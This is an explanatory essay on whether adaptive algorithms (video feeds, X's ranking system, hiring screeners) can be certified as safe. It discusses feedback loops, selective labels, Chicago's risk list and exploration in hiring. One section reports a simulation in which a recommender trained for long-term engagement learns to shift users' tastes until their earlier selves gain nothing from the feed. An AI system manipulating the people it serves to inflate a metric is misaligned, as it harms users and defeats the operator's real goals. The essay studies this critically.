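# Certifying the safety of algorithms that learn from human behaviour

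## Adaptive algorithms and what a safety claim about them says

An adaptive algorithm keeps learning from new data about people after its release, and its behaviour changes as a result. The most familiar kind is the recommender system, which chooses the videos, posts or products that a person sees next. Some hiring software also ranks job applicants, records which of them recruiters pick, and adjusts its later rankings to match. A fixed algorithm applies the same formula until somebody replaces it, so a credit formula that gives forty points for a steady job this year will still do so next year if it hasn't been replaced.

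An engineer who tests a fixed algorithm can expect the result to hold for months, as long as the applicants or viewers stay roughly the same. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning from people's behaviour, so within weeks it may have changed too much for the result to apply. It is an open problem whether anyone can certify such an algorithm as safe, and on what evidence. The problem draws on machine learning, experimental social science, control theory and law.

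The difficulty is that the algorithm influences the behaviour it learns from. Suppose a fifteen-year-old watches a clip about dieting to the end and skips the next two. The platform logs all three events. It then retrains its model, which means refitting it on the logs of many such sessions, and the new model puts more dieting clips near the top of the feed. The viewer now has more of these clips to choose from and watches more. Those views go into the next round of data, where they look like evidence of what the viewer wants, although they partly reflect what the feed offered.

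An algorithm is in a feedback loop, or closed loop, when its output alters something that later comes back as input. Retraining alone does not create one. A rainfall model that its owner refits every night has a memory, but it is still an open loop because the forecast has no effect on the rain. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) takes this distinction from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time.

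### Five places where the loop can close

Pagan and colleagues classify feedback loops by the part of the process that a decision affects. They also built a toy recommender, with 1,000 users in two groups and a single item to recommend, to see the effect of each kind of loop.

A sampling loop changes who uses the system. In the toy recommender, users who did not get the recommendation left, and the probability that a newcomer came from a given group equalled that group's current share of users. The second group was less interested in the item on average (0.3 against 0.7, on a scale from zero to one). It shrank from 504 members to 89 over 10,000 steps, then stayed at that size. A survey of the remaining users would have reached mostly people whom the system suited.

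An individual loop changes the person using the algorithm. Here each recommendation shifted the user's real interest towards the recommended content, so keen users grew keener and lukewarm users lost interest.

A feature loop changes the system's record of a person without changing the person. For example, a person's recorded viewing time depends on which videos the feed shows. This loop helped in the simulation, so feedback is not inherently harmful. The recommender initially underestimated the second group's interest by 0.2, but new clicks corrected the record, and the error had almost disappeared after 50,000 steps.

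In a model loop, the model's decisions determine which examples it learns from. A hiring algorithm, for example, receives data on the skills of the people the firm hired, but not on those of good candidates the firm turned away. Data with this gap are called selective labels.

In an outcome loop, the decision changes the result that the model was trying to predict. Pagan and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges a risky borrower a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In hiring, a manager might assign dull work because of a recruit's low score, then later write a poor review that seems to confirm the score.

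Several of these loops can run at once. An operator who stops retraining the model stops the model loop and usually the outcome loop, which runs only if someone reuses the recorded result. The other three can continue when the model is frozen, because they act on people and their records. Freezing an algorithm therefore makes it easier to test, but its effects can still change.

### Chicago's Strategic Subjects List

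In 2012 the Chicago police began using a series of risk models to predict who would shoot somebody or get shot. The first five versions were called the Strategic Subjects List. The police scored everyone they had arrested in a four-year window, a total of 399,412 people by July 2018, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The police said that a score of 250 or more brought closer attention. In *How Strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List*, Upturn counted 287,404 people above that score, or 72% of the people in the data the police released.

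Matias and Wright (2022), in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*, treat the list as a model case of harmful feedback. In their account, each patrol gave the software new information about whom officers had met, the software moved those people up the list, and the police went back to them. The evidence is stronger for some steps in this loop than for others.

The link from the list to police behaviour is the best documented. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, followed the 426 people on the first version for a year and compared them with similar people who were not on it. District commanders had received no specific guidance on using the names, and mostly told their officers to make contact. People on the list were 50% more likely to have at least one contact card, the police record of an encounter. They were no less likely to be shot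 or killed. They were also 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though that figure is based on nine people on the list and five in the matched group. The police attributed the higher arrest rate to officers looking through the list for suspects after a shooting.

Version 5 of the score counted arrests for violence, weapons and narcotics, whether or not they led to a conviction. If officers arrested a man because he was on the list, that arrest could therefore raise his score in the next version. The Chicago Office of Inspector General adds that people who got a police warning visit because of their score may have faced harsher charges at their next arrest.

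But nobody measured whether policing raised later scores, and there are reasons to doubt that it raised them much. Saunders and colleagues found no significant rise in arrests overall, and the score used arrests, not contact cards. By Upturn's estimate, age alone accounted for about 89% of the variation in scores, so an extra arrest could have had little effect. Any feedback was also slow. A police order called for daily recalculation, but the Inspector General found that the scores did not change from August 2016 to January 2019. The list did bring extra police attention without any measurable protection, but there is no evidence that it caused a runaway feedback loop.

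A much-repeated story, with which Matias and Wright open, wrongly places Wilmer Catalan-Ramirez, whom immigration agents injured and detained in 2017, on the Strategic Subjects List. According to The Intercept's *Caught in a Gang Dragnet and Detained by ICE* (2018), he was instead in the police gang database. Officers had gravely wronged him by entering him there twice, as a member of two rival gangs, but they did so by hand rather than by algorithm.

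The most important fact about Chicago for certification is that the careful evaluation covered a version the police had already replaced. When the study of version 1 came out in 2016, the police announced that they were already using version 5. The Inspector General found that nobody had evaluated versions 2 to 5.

### Judges and mirrors

Matias and Wright conclude more generally that a test for bias does not suit an adaptive algorithm. They use "bias" to mean a tendency to mistake or wrongly penalise one group on average. That idea suits a judge, whom everyone expects to be impartial, but an adaptive algorithm works more like a mirror. In 2014 the discussion site Reddit spread stolen intimate photographs of the actor Jennifer Lawrence because users clicked on them and voted for them, and its ranking system was meant to reflect that behaviour. Asking whether the ranking judged her pictures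 impartially would miss the problem. Equal treatment would not have fixed it, since, as they point out, nobody would be better off if Reddit had spread stolen pictures of famous men just as widely.

The second half of this argument seems right, but the first half claims too much, because anyone can count the outcomes for each group, whether the system makes its own judgements or reflects human behaviour. The usual way to compare those outcomes is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a ranker selects 30% of men and 24% of women, women's impact ratio is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8, which is the usual warning threshold in the United States.

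The same kind of comparison works for Chicago's list, where being selected was a burden. Filter's *The Lessons of Chicago’s Disastrous “Crime Prediction” Experiment* cites a 2017 newspaper investigation which found that 85% of the people with the highest score were African American, in a city that was 30.1% Black. On those figures, a Black resident was about thirteen times as likely as any other resident to have the top score. Black residents also accounted for 72.5% of arrests in 2016, which works out at an arrest rate about six times that of everyone else. The racial disparity was therefore larger at the top of the list than in arrests. Part of the gap may come from violent offences, which had a wider disparity in arrests and to which the score gave weight. Across everyone with a score, the Inspector General found the same demographic breakdown as in arrests. That breakdown is proportionate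 if the baseline is arrests, but badly skewed if it is the city's population. The disparity can be calculated even when scores only reproduce the pattern of arrests, but the calculation cannot settle which baseline is fair.

The list reflected past behaviour, but its risk scores were also predictions, which can be wrong. Of the 405 people killed in Chicago in the year after the first version came out, three were on it. A résumé ranker similarly reflects recruiters' past decisions, and it also in effect rejects the applicants it ranks lowest.

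The argument still supports two narrower but important points. A comparison between groups on one day describes only how the algorithm behaved that day, and the people it learns from keep changing their behaviour. For some harms, parity between groups is the wrong goal, because the harm itself has to be rare.

### What "safe" has to name

An audit examines how a system behaves, usually at one time and often without access to its internals. An impact assessment is broader. As Matias and Wright describe it, assessors identify a system's effects, judge whether they are good or bad, assign responsibility and recommend action, and they consult the communities affected. Certification is a formal judgement by an accountable party that the evidence supports a safety claim under stated conditions. Unlike an audit, which can be limited to past behaviour, certification makes a claim about future behaviour,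 and there is little theory to support such a claim. Matias and Wright held that nobody could yet reliably predict how people and adaptive algorithms would affect each other. In *Humans and algorithms work together — so study them together* (2023), Matias wants researchers to close this gap by studying the two as a single subject.

A certifier also needs a claim that could turn out to be false. "This feed is safe for teenagers" is too vague to test until someone specifies five things. The first is the harm, which could be a single upsetting video or a steady run of them. The second is the acceptable limit, since a platform with millions of users will never reach zero. The third is the population, because a low average over all users can hide a high rate among thirteen-year-olds. The fourth is the period, because the feed will have changed by next month. The fifth is how confident the certifier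 must be, given that the evidence comes from a finite number of people. If the claim leaves any of these open, an operator can fill it in afterwards in whatever way makes the claim true.

This claim includes all five: *a résumé ranker that its operator retrains every week will keep women's impact ratio at or above 0.8 for twelve months, with 95% confidence*. Here, a candidate is selected if the ranker puts them forward to recruiters.

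An example shows how demanding the claim is. Suppose that 200 women and 200 men apply in one week, and the ranker puts forward 54 of the women and 60 of the men. The impact ratio is 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.9, comfortably above the 0.8 threshold. But with so few people, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.66 to 1.23, so the week's data are compatible with a true ratio well below 0.8. Pooling fifty-two such weeks would narrow the interval to roughly 0.86 to 0.94, but pooling treats the weeks as repeated draws from one unchanging process, and weekly retraining is meant to change the process. A good yearly ratio can also hide a month in which the ratio fell below 0.8.

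On the stricter reading, the ratio has to hold for all fifty-two weekly models, so the 95% must cover the whole year. If each week had an independent 5% chance of failure, the chance of no failures in fifty-two weeks would be about 7%.

Video feeds need a different sort of claim: *the feed will keep the share of minors' accounts receiving repeated self-harm content below a stated limit*. This claim sets a ceiling rather than comparing groups, so an operator cannot meet it by exposing boys and girls equally. Whoever makes the claim must still specify the limit, the period, the confidence level, and how many videos in how many days count as "repeated". They must also define "minors' accounts", because a platform that counts only declared ages will leave out a twelve-year-old who entered a false birth date.

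## How recommender systems learn from users and change what they see

Whether a video feed can keep self-harm content below a stated limit depends on how it picks each item. This process is easiest to follow at X, formerly Twitter, which has released much of the code behind its "For You" feed.

### From a hundred million posts to one screen

Ranking every post for every user would take too long, so the system first selects a smaller set, a step engineers call candidate retrieval. According to Business Today's *Decoding X's algorithm*, X's system scans more than 100 million posts and narrows them to about 1,500. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest from strangers whose posts match the user's interests. The system also drops duplicates, outdated posts and posts containing words the user has muted. Posts excluded at this stage cannot appear, even if they would have scored well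 later.

A model then predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to, repost or click on each remaining post. Platforms differ in what they predict. Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 used ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). TikTok reportedly predicted how long a person would watch a video.

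X describes the final score as a weighted combination of the predicted probabilities, w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, where each p is the probability of one action and each w is a ranking weight, the value the company puts on that action. X published its working weights in August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as a like.

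Here is what such a weight can do to three posts. The probabilities are invented, and a like counts 1 throughout.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a copied link | Score if a copied link counts 10 | Score if a copied link counts 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Recipe | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Rumour about a school | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

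At a weight of 10 the photo comes first and the rumour last. At 40 the order is exactly reversed, although the user, the posts and the predictions are the same. The change is also abrupt. Nothing moves until the weight passes 25, and by 34 the reversal is complete, so a tester who tried 10, 15 and 20 would have found no effect at all. (The figure of 40 does exaggerate how much link-copying matters, because people copy links much less often than they like posts. Even at that weight, the photo gets most of its score from likes.)

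A feed that ranked purely by score would keep showing items the model already rated highly. Many recommenders therefore explore, giving some places to items whose scores are uncertain to collect data on them. The bonus for new authors that Antipov found in X's code has this effect, whether or not X intended it.

The platform logs what it showed and what the user did, and retraining on those logs changes the predicted probabilities. The ranking weights normally change only when somebody edits them, so either part of the score can change without the other.

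### What the log leaves out

People can click only on what the feed shows them. The average X user sees 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. That is at most 2% of one batch of 1,500 candidates. The log contains no clicks on the other candidates, but the user might still have liked them.

A post's position also distorts the data. Suppose two posts are equally appealing, and one in ten people who notice either post will click on it. If 90% of users notice the post at the top and 30% notice the one in tenth place, the click rates will be 9% and 3%. A model that uses those rates to measure appeal will score the top post three times as high and keep it at the top.

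An operator who knows how often people notice each position can correct for this by dividing each item's click rate by the share of people who notice its position, so 9% / 0.9 and 3% / 0.3 both give 10%. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* proposes another correction, which uses causal inference to adjust for the recommender's influence on its own training data. Division does not work for an item that nobody saw, since it has zero clicks out of zero views, and only exploration can supply the missing data.

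Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto (2020), in *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction*, simulated a recommender that does no exploring. A simple classifier (Naive Bayes) had to predict which items one user would like. In each round the algorithm showed an item, the simulated user labelled it correctly, and the classifier updated. They did 40 runs of 200 rounds each. They compared a filter, which favoured items it expected the user to like, with a rule that picked the items the classifier was least sure about and one that picked at random.

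The blind spot is the set of relevant items that the classifier gave less than a 50% chance of being relevant. A recommender would probably hide these. On artificial data made of two well-separated clouds of points, the filter left 4% of relevant items in the blind spot. On real film ratings from a heavy user of MovieLens, a public ratings dataset, it left 75%.

Those percentages give the size of the blind spot at the end of a run, and the loop did not create all of it. In the artificial data, about seven of the 200 relevant items (3.5%) were already in the blind spot at the start. In the film data, the classifier used only each film's genres, which are a crude guide to one person's taste, so it would probably have misclassified many films under any rule. The comparison between rules is better evidence of feedback. The filter enlarged the blind spot for all eight MovieLens users in the study,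 while random selection shrank it for five and enlarged it for two.

The filter can correct a mistake only if the user rates the film, so it learns from showing a film the user dislikes but not from hiding one the user would have loved. More feedback made this problem worse. On the artificial data, the blind spot grew by 1.22 standard deviations when the user labelled everything and by 0.8 when the user labelled half. It did not grow when the user labelled one item in a hundred (about two labels per run).

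The simulated user's tastes never changed, so a feed can narrow even when the user stays the same. We cannot tell from the simulation how large the effect is on a real platform, which pools data from millions of users. There, another user's click may bring a hidden film back into view. Sun and colleagues left pooled data and experiments with people to future work.

### Clicks and wishes

Even a complete log records only behaviour, such as clicks, which are a proxy for what the designer usually wants to know: whether people are glad they saw a post. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2023) use the title phrase for any task whose goal involves a mental state that the data do not measure, so that somebody has to infer it from behaviour.

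A hypothetical smart pantry tracks what its owner eats and reorders it. The owner cannot resist Doritos and has always coped by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry replaces the small bags with large ones, then orders more large ones, because the owner eats whatever is there. It predicts the owner's eating well, but the owner would happily give it away. More data would not fix the pantry, because it would only improve those predictions. The pantry needs some theory of when people act against their own wishes.

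One such theory is that people behave differently when they act automatically than when they deliberate. Kleinberg and colleagues support it with an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. In the United States, Facebook's feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, although users said they valued both equally. In India, the audit found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims. The feature that suggests new friends, where people choose more deliberately, did not show the pattern, and in a laboratory version time pressure seemed to increase the bias. This is decent evidence that a ranking based on hasty clicks reproduces the biases people show when they act quickly.

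Milli and colleagues compared engagement ranking with users' stated preferences. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

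Averaged over all tweets, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection to the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations, which is evidence against the view that engagement ranking simply exploits its users. For political tweets, however, they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets the algorithm picked were much angrier (0.75 standard deviations) and left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17). Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithmic feed made people spend more time on the site. An operator could therefore report rising use while showing users political posts they would rather not have seen.

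One remedy is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues tested this by choosing each participant's ten best-rated tweets from the roughly twenty they had collected. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A variant that broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one did better, cutting hostile content without adding more from the reader's own side. In the Facebook audit, by contrast, ranking by stated preference reduced the tilt towards people's own race or religion. Perhaps the results differ because people favour their political allies on purpose but their own ethnic group without thinking.

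Survey answers are also behaviour, and people may answer as the person they would like to be. A certifier who replaces clicks with surveys is still using a proxy, though probably a better one for regret. The study also covers only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm also influenced the study's chronological baseline, because people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them.

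### When it pays to change the viewer

So far we have assumed that the viewer's tastes are fixed. If recommendations can change those tastes, an algorithm that maximises engagement over a long period can increase engagement by changing them.

Suppose a viewer with broad tastes clicks ten times a week on a varied feed, or 100 times in ten weeks. If the feed switched to angry political clips, the viewer would click only six times a week for the first three weeks, but would develop a strong appetite for the clips and click fourteen times a week for the remaining seven. The total would be 3 × 6 + 7 × 14 = 116 clicks. An algorithm that maximises this week's clicks will keep the varied feed, because switching would reduce them from ten to six, but one that maximises the ten-week total will switch, even if nobody programmed it to manipulate viewers.

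Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied this incentive in simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Some tastes are easier to serve, because more content suits them or because people who hold them strongly engage more or behave more predictably. The simulated users' tastes drifted towards those the feed seemed likely to satisfy. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another, by reinforcement learning, to maximise total engagement over many steps. They then evaluated each recommender's choices by the users' initial tastes and by the tastes users would have developed under a random feed.

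| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under a random feed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender achieved the most engagement by changing users' tastes until their earlier selves would have got nothing from the feed. The short-term recommender also changed users' tastes, but less. A penalty for straying from the two comparison tastes largely fixed the problem. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting loss of engagement slight, but it was about 30% of what the unpenalised long-term recommender achieved, which few companies would consider slight. The comparison tastes are also debatable, because people can change their minds for good reasons, and a feed that prevented this would cause a different kind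 of harm.

Real operators cannot see their users' tastes, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from logged choices. The model's estimates correctly ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but they put the unpenalised system's value, measured by users' initial tastes, at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. An estimate with the wrong sign might be good enough for choosing between two recommenders, but it is not good enough for certifying that one of them stays within a limit.

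Carroll and colleagues built a setting where manipulation would be rewarded, and they wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice. Other work is also theoretical. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021) offers a framework from Meta for how the feedback loop strengthens existing tastes. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2024) models how recommendations change a person's tendency to consume harmful content. If that tendency rises with exposure, a system that meets a self-harm limit in the first month could exceed it in the sixth with no change to the code. But the models assume a rule for how people change, and researchers still need to test whether people follow it.

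The evidence from real people is more limited and more mixed. Milli and colleagues observed a change in how readers felt just after reading a tweet. They also cite randomised experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months. They note that later studies challenged early claims that YouTube led viewers to extreme channels, finding that people often got there through subscriptions and links from other sites.

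None of this rules out slow change, or change in what everybody posts, which an experiment on individual users would miss. Tech Policy Press' *From filter bubbles, echo chambers, and rabbit holes to feedback loops* proposes testing each stage of the loop separately, and warns against inferring effects on society from effects on individuals. There is good evidence that ranking changes what people see, and some evidence that it changes their mood. The evidence that it also causes lasting changes in taste, which then feed into the next model, comes mainly from simulation.

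### Recommender failures as failures of control

Safety engineers often treat an accident as a failure of control, whether the thing out of control is a car or a chemical plant. Liu and Dean (2022), in *Engineering a Safer Recommender System*, apply this approach to recommenders. The algorithm is the controller, its recommendations are its actions, and the user is the process it acts on. (They add that they borrow the language of engineering and do not endorse mind control.)

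Controlling a process requires a goal that includes safety limits, actions that affect the process, a model of how it responds, and enough feedback to tell what state it is in. A car's autopilot meets these requirements reasonably well: it must not hit other cars, steering has a known effect, physics describes the motion, and engineers can add sensors. A recommender has a clear goal for clicks, but watch time does not measure what matters for a limit such as "do not make the user more depressed", and nobody has reliable equations for how a person will respond.

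Liu and Dean sort three well-known failures by the condition that broke down. One was Facebook's 2018 change to its feed, which favoured posts that drew long comments in the hope of encouraging healthier conversations. The Wall Street Journal later uncovered internal reports that the change had made the platform more toxic and divisive. Liu and Dean attribute this to a bad model of how people would respond. They think it plausible that long comments had little to do with anger until Facebook began to reward them, and that people's behaviour then strengthened the link. The head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained of "pressure to make bad content or underperform". If Liu and Dean are right, testing the new ranking on old logs would not have revealed the harm, because it arose only after people reacted to the change.

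YouTube Kids initially waited for viewers to flag disturbing videos, but small children seldom flag anything and may keep watching what upsets them. YouTube then moved to relying on creators it had approved in advance. This narrowed what the algorithm could show children, although the company learned no more about how they felt. When harm is hard to observe, restricting what a system can do is often a more practical way to make it safe than trying to improve the feedback it receives.

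Facebook delivered job and housing advertisements unevenly by race and gender, partly because its system targeted the people most likely to click. The fault was in the system's goal, which left out a legal duty that the company could have included. This is the easiest of the three failures to audit, because an outsider with access to delivery data can count who received each advertisement.

The sorting may be too tidy. Liu and Dean call it preliminary and base it on press reports, and a critic could say that Facebook's goal in 2018 was as faulty as its model. The four conditions look more useful as questions to ask before release. They also cover only the loop between algorithm and user, whereas *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* (Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) argues that weaknesses in human oversight can also make failures more likely. *Accounting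 for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) calls for designers to describe mathematically how a system and its users affect each other, partly so that somebody can monitor it. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) also analyses the people who create the content.

### How X's feed changed in 2025 and 2026

Elon Musk, who owns X, said that AI alone had driven the feed since November 2025. The ranking model that X released in January 2026 is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that X took the design from Grok-1, a language model made by its sister company xAI. The ranking model uses a user's past actions to predict how they will react to a post, whereas a language model uses the preceding words to predict the next one.

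According to Social Media Today, Phoenix, the part of X's system that finds posts from strangers, bases its predictions on the last 128 posts that the user engaged with. Its recommendations can therefore change even if X freezes the model. Someone who engages with forty posts a day would replace all 128 in just over three days, so an evaluator could test the same code and parameters on Monday and Friday and see two different feeds. Retraining, new ranking weights and new filters add further changes.

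X has been inconsistent in telling outsiders about these changes. Social Media Today notes that X published its algorithm in 2023 and promised to keep the code current, but never updated it. In January 2026 Musk promised a new release every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. An update dated 15 May (X, 2026) let outsiders run the whole process from retrieval to ranking, and added components for advertising and content analysis. On 13 August X released the working weights and the code that filters posts, which Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* includes the filters for problematic content.

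Published code is evidence about a feed only if the company runs that code. In July 2026, Musk said that X would open its entire codebase after a security review and invite third parties to check that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Such a check would be useful and would show how X turns probabilities into a ranking, but not what those probabilities will be next month, because they depend on what users do in the meantime and how X retrains the model.

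## How hiring algorithms learn from recruiters' decisions

Hiring algorithms learn mainly from decisions that recruiters and managers make during the hiring process, because an employer may wait months to find out how a recruit turned out and never finds out how most applicants would have done. The recorded outcome that a model learns to predict is called a label, and in hiring it depends on which stage of the process it comes from.

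### Who supplies the label

| Stage | What the tool predicts | Who supplies the label | Who has no label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advert | Who will click or apply | Job seekers | People who never saw the advert |
| First contact | Who will welcome an approach | Recruiters choose whom to contact, and candidates reply | Anyone the recruiters passed over, and anyone who did not reply |
| Shortlist | Who would get an offer after an interview | Interviewers and managers | Applicants who got no interview |
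| Job | Who will perform well | Supervisors | Everyone the firm did not hire |

The last label is closest to what an employer wants to know, but it covers the fewest people, so most tools use an earlier one. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, trained its candidate recommender on candidates' replies to its recruiters (Kaya and Bogers, 2026, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*). Over 27 months the recruiters contacted candidates about 1.35 million times. About 15% of these contacts received a positive reply, 14% a negative one and 71% none, so even this earlier label was missing for most contacts.

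The vendor pymetrics, which assesses applicants through online games, used a different label. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how it built a model for each client. At least 50 of the client's current employees in the role played the games and served as positive examples, and random profiles from the pymetrics database served as negative ones. The model therefore measured how closely an applicant resembled people the client already employed. The label recorded only that the client had hired these employees and that they had stayed, not whether they were good at the job.

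A label can also mix several judgements. *Delegation in Hiring* (Cowgill and Perkowski, 2024) points out that outside recruiters have to consider both whether the employer would want to make an offer and whether the candidate would accept it. A recruiter may skip a brilliant candidate who seems sure to refuse, which looks the same in the data as skipping a weak one.

### Tools that keep learning and tools that stay fixed

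Automated screening is common, but it is unclear how much of it keeps learning. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, cite a 2020 survey in which 39% of human resources executives reported using predictive analytics in hiring, up from 10% in 2016. In a 2021 survey of employers in the United States, Britain and Germany, 94% used some automated tool to filter or rank candidates, including simple software that checks a CV against a list of requirements. Neither figure separates tools that keep learning from those that don't, and Li and colleagues warn that even basic adoption rates are unreliable.

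The best-documented deployed tools stayed unchanged for long periods. Jobindex did not retrain its recommender during the 27 months of the study. Each pymetrics model always gave the same score to the same gameplay, which allowed Bommasani and colleagues to rerun old models on new combinations of applicants and jobs. The résumé ranker in our example of a safety claim, which its operator retrains every week, may be an exception in practice.

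A fixed tool can still be part of a slow feedback loop. If a client orders a new model after three years, the employees used as positive examples will include people the old model recommended. The feedback then occurs once per release instead of once a week, and a certifier who examines a single release will not see it.

### How bad luck becomes permanent

Selective labels can turn a chance result into a lasting exclusion, even if nobody is prejudiced. Suppose a firm recruits from two colleges, and 30% of the graduates of each would succeed in the job. The firm hires ten graduates from each. If fewer than two of a college's ten hires succeed, the firm never hires from that college again.

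A college fails this test if fewer than two of its ten graduates succeed. The probability of no successes is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028. The probability of exactly one is 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹, or about 0.121. Bad luck alone therefore has about a 15% chance of excluding a given college and about a 28% chance of excluding at least one of the two.

No later data will correct the error. If a college gets a lucky start, the firm keeps hiring from it, and its observed success rate drifts back towards 30%. An unlucky college's observed rate stays at 10% or zero, even if the firm retrains the algorithm every night, because the firm collects no more data about that college. The film recommender in the previous section had the same defect.

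Small groups are more likely to be wrongly excluded. If the firm had tried fifty graduates of the first college and ten of the second, the chance of wrongly excluding the first would have been about 4%, against 15% for the second, even though the rule is the same for both colleges and their graduates are equally good.

Real tools seldom apply a rule this crude, but a persistently low score has the same effect. In *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) use the term "censoring" for cases where a system rejects everyone with certain features in every round, and so never observes how any of them would have done. In one simulation, they took a group that made up 15% of the population and left its successful members out of the initial data. The system then rejected everyone in the group in every later round.

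The problem would not have shown up in the firm's own records. Chien and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure.

| System | AUC on the data it collected | AUC on an unbiased sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Started with representative data | 0.795 | 0.756 |
| Started with the gap, and censored the group | 0.811 | 0.660 |

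A firm that compared the two systems on the data they had collected would have chosen the worse one.

Censoring can also start from a temporary decision. In another simulation, the operator changed the acceptance threshold only in the first round, but the system rejected the same group from then on. Poor records can also cause censoring. In a third example, 70% of a group would succeed, but the records omit 40% of those successes. The recorded success rate is therefore 42%, and a model that accepts only people with a better than even chance of success rejects the whole group. In a workplace, this could happen if supervisors overlooked good work by one group.

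Some of the people a system never accepts would have failed, so censoring isn't always a mistake. But the only way to find out whether they would have failed is to accept a few of them.

### Exploring on purpose

Li and colleagues tested whether a hiring algorithm could avoid this trap by deliberately picking some applicants about whom it was unsure. They used past applications to a Fortune 500 firm for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. One algorithm estimated each applicant's chance of getting and accepting an offer after an interview, and chose the applicants with the highest estimates. This is how hiring software based on machine learning normally works. The other algorithm added a bonus for uncertainty, so that its score was

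estimated chance + 1.96 × standard error of the estimate.

The score is an applicant's estimated chance plus a bonus of about 1.96 times the standard error, a multiplier taken from a 2024 version of *Hiring as Exploration*. An applicant with a familiar background might have an estimate of 20% and a standard error of 2 points, which gives a score of 20 + 3.9 = 23.9. An applicant with an unusual background might have an estimate of 15% and a standard error of 8 points, which gives 15 + 15.7 = 30.7, so the second applicant gets the interview. If similar applicants then do badly, the standard error shrinks, and so does the bonus.

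| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Share of those chosen who would be hired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The firm's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

The conventional algorithm tripled the hiring rate but more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those chosen. The exploring algorithm's hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the conventional algorithm's, but it chose almost six times as many Black and Hispanic applicants. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring algorithm, it still chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did.

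Neither algorithm decided who got an interview, so the hiring rates are estimates. Li and colleagues also faced the selective labels problem, because they knew outcomes only for people the firm had interviewed. First, they compared interviewed applicants with one another. Those with high algorithmic scores were much more likely to get hired, while the recruiters' preferences had almost no relation to the outcome. Second, they estimated the rates in the table by using interviewed applicants to stand in for similar people who got no interview. Third, they used the firm's random assignment of applicants to strict or lenient screeners. Candidates who got through only because their screener was lenient did better if the exploring algorithm had scored them highly.

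The algorithms did better than the recruiters under all three methods, which is good evidence about the direction of the effect. But the replay could update each algorithm only on people the firm had interviewed, so the exploring algorithm could learn nothing about kinds of applicant the recruiters had never interviewed. The outcome measured was also the firm's own decision to hire, and performance ratings existed for only a small subset of recruits.

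In an extension of the study, Li and colleagues simulated changes in applicants' quality over time and found that the exploring algorithms learned about these changes more effectively. This matters because a group that used to do badly may improve, and a tool that no longer selects its members for interviews will miss the improvement.

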